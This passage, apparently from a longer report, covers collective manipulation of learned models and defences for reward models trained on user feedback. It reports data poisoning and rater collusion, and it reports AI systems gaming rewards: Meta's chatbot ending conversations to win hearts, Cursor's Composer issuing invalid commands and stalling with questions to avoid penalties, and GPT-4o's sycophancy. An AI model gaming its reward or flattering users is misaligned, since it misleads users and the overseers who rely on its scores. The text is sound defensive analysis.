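where only groups with a different target count as rivals. If a group with 1% of the data faces a rival with 2%, and a tenth of the rival's data carries the first group's signal, the guarantee drops by 20 percentage points, from about 90% to 70%. In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, a second group reduced the first one's effectiveness by as much as 75%. Karan and colleagues point out that two groups can spoil each other's plans even when they use different symbols, perhaps because the model treats the symbols as similar.

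Groups also have to act before they know whether the plan will work. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members can pool their unaltered data to estimate how strongly everyone else's data will counteract their efforts. In a simulated car-rating platform with a million users, a group wanted the model to rate certain SUVs as poor. According to the pooled estimates, the group needed about 10% of users to be sure of a large effect, but just under 5% was enough in the simulation.

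The estimates are cautious because they allow for sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of members. A group made up of 5% of users has four times as many members on a platform with two million users as on one with 500,000, so its margin of error is half as large. A group with a given share of users can therefore plan better on a larger platform, though it has to recruit more people. The method also assumes that members resemble other users. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign against SUVs would probably attract people who have little data on SUVs to pool.

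Even the 5% is far more than the résumé experiment required, probably because many ordinary ratings describe similar SUVs and weaken the effect of the group's data, whereas almost nobody used the rare symbol by chance. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several groups that know only part of one another's plans.

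### Campaigns by users and workers

Many people already try to influence what an algorithm shows to others. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this purpose. Some belong to movements that promote authors or creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

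Fedorova and colleagues use game theory to ask when such a movement can succeed. Their recommender can learn only the strongest patterns in users' tastes. Suppose 90 readers like only a popular book, 10 like only a niche one, and each gives their favourite a rating of 1. The strength of the pattern (its singular value) is then about 9.5 for the popular book and 3.2 for the niche one. If the system ignores patterns weaker than 4, it can offer the ten readers only the popular book.

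Now suppose 30 of the 90 also give the niche book a rating of 0.8. The weaker pattern rises to about 4.6, the system learns it, and all 100 readers get their favourite. If the 30 had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have wrongly classified them as niche readers and recommended the wrong book to them. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a well-judged campaign like this can help some users without hurting any. The platform benefits too, because its recommendations improve and users interact with more content.

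They also tested the idea on reading records from the website Goodreads, using a small language model as the recommender. The campaign clearly improved recommendations for the niche readers it was meant to help and barely affected overall accuracy. But the collective consisted of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books, so the test doesn't show what a small collective could do.

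Workers have also tried collective action. In the #DeclineNow campaign, drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash urged one another to turn down low-paid jobs so that the app would raise its pay offers. Both papers by Battiloro and colleagues mention the campaign as the inspiration for a mathematical model of drivers and delivery platforms, but neither gives figures for its effect on pay, so they don't show whether it worked.

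Such a campaign could raise pay in two ways. A job that every driver refuses has to go out again at a higher fee, and software that later learns from those refusals may start with higher offers. The first effect needs far more participants than planting a signal does. Suppose the app offers each job to five nearby drivers in turn before it raises the fee. If 30% of drivers take part, all five will refuse only about one job in 400. If 90% take part, all five will refuse 59% of jobs. Free riding is also a serious problem, because each refusal costs a member money and gives the job to someone who stayed out.

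DoorDash could best measure the effect, by comparing fees for similar jobs between areas where more drivers took part and areas where fewer did. Drivers see only their own offers, which also change with demand and the number of drivers on the road.

### Which models are most exposed

A fixed rule such as Edgenuity's keyword check can't be changed this way, because it learns nothing from the pupils. Among models that do learn from users, those that fit their training data most closely are the easiest to steer. In the résumé experiment, a group needed fewer members with each extra round of training. Gauthier and colleagues cite research by Cinà and others on regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data. In that research, stronger regularisation generally made models harder to manipulate but slightly less accurate on clean data.

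Another defence is differential privacy, which protects users' privacy by limiting the influence of any one record and adding random noise during training. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies its effect on collectives, and Battiloro and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that it can make them less successful.

Inconsistent labels make a model easier to manipulate, as the experiment with random labels showed. If raters often disagree, as Pearson's did about templates, a scorer trained on their marks would have weaker evidence to counter a planted signal. Better agreement between raters is therefore also a defence.

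Frequent updates help a group that can observe them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a collective that can respond to every training step can steer a model to a target, as long as the other data never pushes the model too strongly in another direction. This could matter for systems that learn continuously from users, including those that learn from votes on a chatbot's answers.

A larger dataset does not necessarily protect the operator either. The bound depends on the group's share of the data, so ten times as much data would require ten times as many members. But Hardt and colleagues cite a result by Manoj and Blum that a fixed number of altered records can be enough if the model can memorise them.

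An operator can measure how vulnerable its model is by planting a harmless signal in a copy of its training data. It would start with 0.01% of the records, then increase the share and retrain each time until the signal works. It should test rare words as well as rare symbols, because removing invisible characters would stop the symbol but not the word. If 300 records are enough and a forum for applicants has 50,000 members, the model is vulnerable even if nobody has tried to change it yet.

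### Why a campaign can look like an attack

Security researchers use the term data poisoning for altering training data to make a model misbehave. Hardt and colleagues describe their collectives as people legitimately pursuing their own interests, but acknowledge that the technique is closely related to poisoning. Two hundred fans who each add a song to a playlist can produce exactly the same training data as a marketing agency with 200 accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that someone who controls many playlists could use their method for private gain, and that famous artists could use it to become even more dominant.

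Honest data can look the same. If only database administrators hold a certain certificate, it will appear on few résumés and nearly always with the same label. An operator that searches for rare features tied to one label will find useful facts along with planted signals. The operator can retrain the model without the suspicious records to see how much they change its predictions, but this won't show who supplied them or why.

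The operator needs evidence from outside the training data. Accounts that share a payment card or were created within the same hour are more likely to belong to one person. Fans will probably keep playing the song, while an agency's accounts may never play anything. For résumés, the operator can ask an expert whether the feature is relevant to the job.

Even then, the operator has to decide whether real people who coordinate openly are gaming the model, which depends on what the model is meant to measure. Removing all coordinated data would have deprived the niche readers in the Goodreads test of better recommendations. A limit on how much each verified person can contribute is easier to defend, because it would preserve the 200 fans' influence while giving the agency only as much as one person.

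## Protecting reward models that learn from their users

Many chatbots learn from the people who use them. A user clicks thumbs-up on an answer or picks the better of two, and the company trains a reward model on these judgements. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during further training. This training can push the chatbot towards answers the reward model overrates, even if every rater was honest. Users can also make the scores wrong by distorting the judgements the reward model learns from, intentionally or not.

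### From a click to a chatbot

The standard method starts with comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a prediction:

chance that the person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people choose A is 73%. If A scores three points more, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model can then score answers that nobody has compared.

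A click on a single answer doesn't compare it with another answer, so a company can instead train a model to predict the click. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples in which one in ten had a heart.

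Next, the chatbot writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training software adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting version, so training maximises

reward − price × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the chatbot's probabilities of giving each answer have changed. The expression has the same form as a person's payoff in strategic classification, f(x′) − c(x, x′), except that here the operator decides how heavily to penalize change.

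Companies repeat this cycle with each new version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's character chatbots, developed over 15 months. Cursor can release a new version of its coding assistant, Composer, every five hours, trained on how users responded to the last one (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*).

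### When training finds the reward model's mistakes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a chatbot is trained too hard against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on its choices, then optimised chatbots against those models. The chatbots' scores from the trained models kept rising, but their gold scores rose at first and then fell, which is known as overoptimisation.

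The simplest way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score from the imitation. The gold score then follows

gold score = D × (a − b × D), where D = √KL,

and a and b depend on the reward model. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Choosing the best of about 150 answers makes D about 2 and raises the gold score by 1, the most it can gain. Choosing the best of 60,000 makes D about 3.2 and raises the gold score by only 0.66, because the larger search turns up more answers that the imitation overrates.

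More comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, in that it limited how far the chatbot moved but didn't make it any better at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found overoptimisation in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent it.

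By 2026, researchers had a clearer answer to how far a chatbot can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M),

where K is the limit on KL and M is the number of comparisons. They tested this with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Letting the chatbot move much further than log M therefore brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. Extra data also helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The experiments included raters who make random mistakes, but not raters who all lean the same way.

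A reward model also becomes less reliable as the chatbot changes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a fixed model for predicting rewards started out about as useful as one that the researchers kept recalibrating, but got worse as training went on. Meta's figures show a similar decline on real conversations. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch but only 57.5% in December's, where guessing would get 50%. One trained on data up to December predicted 74.2% of the December choices.

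The remedy is to keep collecting judgements of the current chatbot's answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which an expert model grades fresh answers every few hundred training steps, and the reward model learns from the grades. Another common defence is to average several reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a way to reduce the effect of errors peculiar to any one model, but averaging can't remove an error that all the models learned from the same users.

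### Overoptimisation in live products

Version 12 of Meta's character model shows overoptimisation outside the laboratory. Before each release, Nie and colleagues checked how often their reward models preferred the new version to the old one. On users' conversations, successful versions typically won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long randomised test, the share of people using the chatbots hardly changed, but those who used them did so 2.9% less.

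Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed below that and increased use again. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the threshold, because Meta changed other things at the same time. Meta also measures success by how much people use the chatbots, which flattery could increase without benefiting them.

Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts shows how training exploits an error in a reward model. They released three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts. The version with the highest weight got 28% more hearts than the one with none, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the reward model had linked goodbyes with hearts,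 and the chatbot began ending conversations too soon.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users left hearts, but none of those versions had trained directly for hearts. An operator can't assume that an accurate reward model will stay accurate once a chatbot trains against it.

Cursor found two similar problems. It had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so invalid commands on hard tasks carried no penalty, and Composer began to issue them deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

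### How a model differs from a crowd

A crowd of exam candidates and a chatbot in training can exploit a scorer in much the same way. Both try many things, repeat what scores well, and can succeed without knowing the rule. In both cases, the score becomes less informative as they find its weaknesses. The differences affect which defences work:

- **Speed:** Han and colleagues' training ran for about 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four answers to each. That makes roughly five million scored answers in a day or two, while a job-seeker might send 20 applications in a month.
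- **Cost:** A candidate pays for each attempt in time, fees and the risk of punishment. A chatbot's attempts cost the operator computing time. A fine or ban means nothing to the chatbot, but the operator can change the reward or raise the price of moving.
- **Intent:** Someone who recites a template usually knows what they are doing. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so a chatbot can exploit a reward model without any plan to deceive.
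- **Communication:** A trick takes time to pass from one person to another, but a new version of a chatbot brings its tricks to every user at once. Tricks can also spread between models, as Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found among coding agents that worked together.

The operator can restore an earlier version of the chatbot, but it can't make people forget a trick.

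### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

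OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT trains on several reward signals with different weights. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback in particular can favour agreeable answers.

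Changes that are safe separately can do harm together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 1. If clicks have a quarter of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.70. Adding another signal that scores answers the same way as clicks, also with a quarter of the weight, leaves the main signal with only half, and the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70. The chatbot then learns to flatter routinely, even if users' preference for flattery was slight.

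Users didn't have to coordinate for this to happen. Each person could click on what they liked without knowing that others were doing the same, and without wanting to change ChatGPT for anyone else. An operator that looked only for suspicious groups would have missed the problem.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem for a similar reason. The update did well in automated evaluations, but these didn't test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A test that counts users' approval can't easily reveal that training has given approval too much weight. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when user tests look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised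 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Meta found related biases in its own users' clicks. People tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question, so a model trained on those clicks favoured long answers over questions. Users also clicked at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided not to train their chatbot directly on predicted clicks. They used the predictions only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training, and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

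### Averages, medians and colluding raters

Some people do try to change a model on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed experimentally that feedback from a single ordinary user can cause lasting changes in a model's output for all users. A group can supply more of the training data and so have more influence, as the bound on collectives in the previous section implies.

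One defence is to combine ratings so that extreme ones have less influence. Suppose 80 honest raters give an answer an average of 5 out of 10, and 20 colluders give it 10. The mean rises to 6. The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as colluders are a minority. The table assumes that 20 honest raters give a 4, 40 give a 5 and 20 give a 6. Its last two columns also assume that the operator has already identified the colluders.

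| Colluders | Mean | Median | Mean, each colluder counting a quarter | Mean, colluders limited to 5% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.25 |
| 60 | 7.1 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.25 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 10 | 6.2 | 5.25 |

Smaller groups can still shift the median. If the 80 honest ratings were evenly divided among 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the 20 colluders would move both the median and the mean from 5 to 6. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 people give an answer 6 and 40 find it harmful and give it 0, the median is 6 and the mean is 3.6.

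A chatbot's operator seldom has 100 ratings of the same answer, because most answers go to one person, who usually doesn't rate them. The operator therefore has to estimate what each rater values from their ratings of different answers, and then combine those estimates.

### What a strategyproof rule costs

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their view. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing ways of combining ratings from people with different values aren't strategyproof. In one of its examples, adapted here, Ann cares only about detail and Bob only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness.

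If both raters are truthful, a system that maximises their total benefit chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each. But if Ann pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and the system chooses B. This raises Ann's benefit to 0.75 but cuts Bob's to zero, so the total drops from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

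Strategyproof methods, which prevent this completely, can produce poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Following one voter gives very poor results when everyone else wants something different.

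Their alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, leaves raters a small incentive to misreport. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error. It then takes the median value for each feature and chooses the chatbot behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimates within those margins. If a third rater, Cara, valued friendliness as much as Bob does, Ann's pretence would not change the median for friendliness.

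The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Leaving out some smaller terms, the loss of quality is at most about

C₁ × √(F ÷ k) + C₂ × k × √(F ÷ n),

where F is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the setting. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of raters. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, the operator needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. Few users of a chatbot would supply that much.

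The guarantees hold only under strong assumptions. Each rater's values must be a weighted sum of known features, and the chatbot must be able to vary each feature independently. The raters must also represent the wider population, and their comparisons must cover the range of possible behaviour. Strategyproofness is defined for one rater who misreports while everyone else's data stays fixed, so it gives no guarantee against groups that coordinate.

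*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that ordinary training approaches a strategyproof voting rule when raters can only say which answer they prefer, and so can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Both results are mathematical. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor don't mention using a median or a strategyproof rule in their accounts of training on live feedback, so an operator that adopted one would have little practical experience to draw on. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that operators should design how they select and reward raters, as well as choosing a formula.

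### Weighting raters and keeping some apart

An operator can give less weight to raters who contradict themselves or often disagree with trusted experts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from real datasets, and the majority view of whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters may be inconsistent because they have no real opinion or because the question is hard, so these reversals don't prove that the new verdicts were better.

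Colluders can exploit weighting too, by answering the checking questions honestly and lying on the rest. Weighting by agreement can also silence people with unusual but sincere views. The operator should mix checking questions with ordinary ones and report whose ratings lose weight, by language and region.

Filtering only to remove random disagreement may not be worth the effort. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers from real users' conversations. A reward model trained only on unanimous verdicts predicted other unanimous verdicts 70.9% of the time. One trained on a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for each pair did just as well, at 71.0%. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but the errors of colluders or flattered users don't.

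Agreement among annotators mattered much more for testing than for training. When Nie and colleagues tested on single annotators' verdicts, training seemed to bring almost no improvement, but it raised accuracy by about four percentage points when they tested on unanimous verdicts. An operator should therefore have several people judge each answer in its test set, even if it trains on single judgements.

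Those test judgements should come from trusted raters whose verdicts never enter training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements because a high reward-model score is not enough evidence that a chatbot is good. If the score keeps rising but the trusted raters stop preferring the new version, the operator should stop training. About 800 comparisons give a good chance of telling a 55% preference for the new version from an even split. The raters should score honesty and usefulness separately from pleasantness, or they may make the same mistake as the users.

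Evidence from deployed systems supports this defence but doesn't isolate its effect. Meta used trained annotators as its main source of rewards, and seven of its eight versions after launch increased use, but no test compared them with otherwise identical versions trained without the annotators. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that its user tests did not detect, but the company didn't act on it.

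### Limiting how far feedback can move an update

The most direct protection is to limit the total weight of user feedback. Han and colleagues tested this on live users. In training, they weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. With predicted hearts weighted at 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7%, the helpfulness score fell by 4%, and the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes that appeared at 0.3. They also tried removing feedback that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped only slightly, so they kept hostile feedback in the data and relied on the separate safety reward.

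That experiment limited the influence of all users together. An operator can also limit the influence of each verified person, or of any group of accounts that behave alike. In the table, limiting colluders to 5% of the weight kept the mean at 5.25 no matter how many joined, but only because the operator knew who they were. Meta limits each chatbot character to 3% of the conversations it selects for training. It does this to keep the training data varied, and reports no test of the limit against manipulation. A group could also get around the limit by spreading its ratings across many characters.

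Operators can make manipulation harder by choosing signals that take more effort to fake than a click. Cursor measures whether users keep the code that Composer writes and whether they send a dissatisfied reply. In a live comparison, its training method increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Someone who wanted to reward bad code would have to leave it in a project, though they could create a worthless project to do so. Cursor's comparison did not test whether Composer could resist this kind of manipulation.

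Limiting each update separately may not be enough when releases are frequent. A company that releases a version every five hours releases about 34 a week. If a group can move the average rating by only 0.02 points per release, and the effects add up, the rating can move by almost 0.7 points in a week. The operator should therefore also limit the total change over a longer period, and have its trusted raters compare each new version with one from a month earlier.
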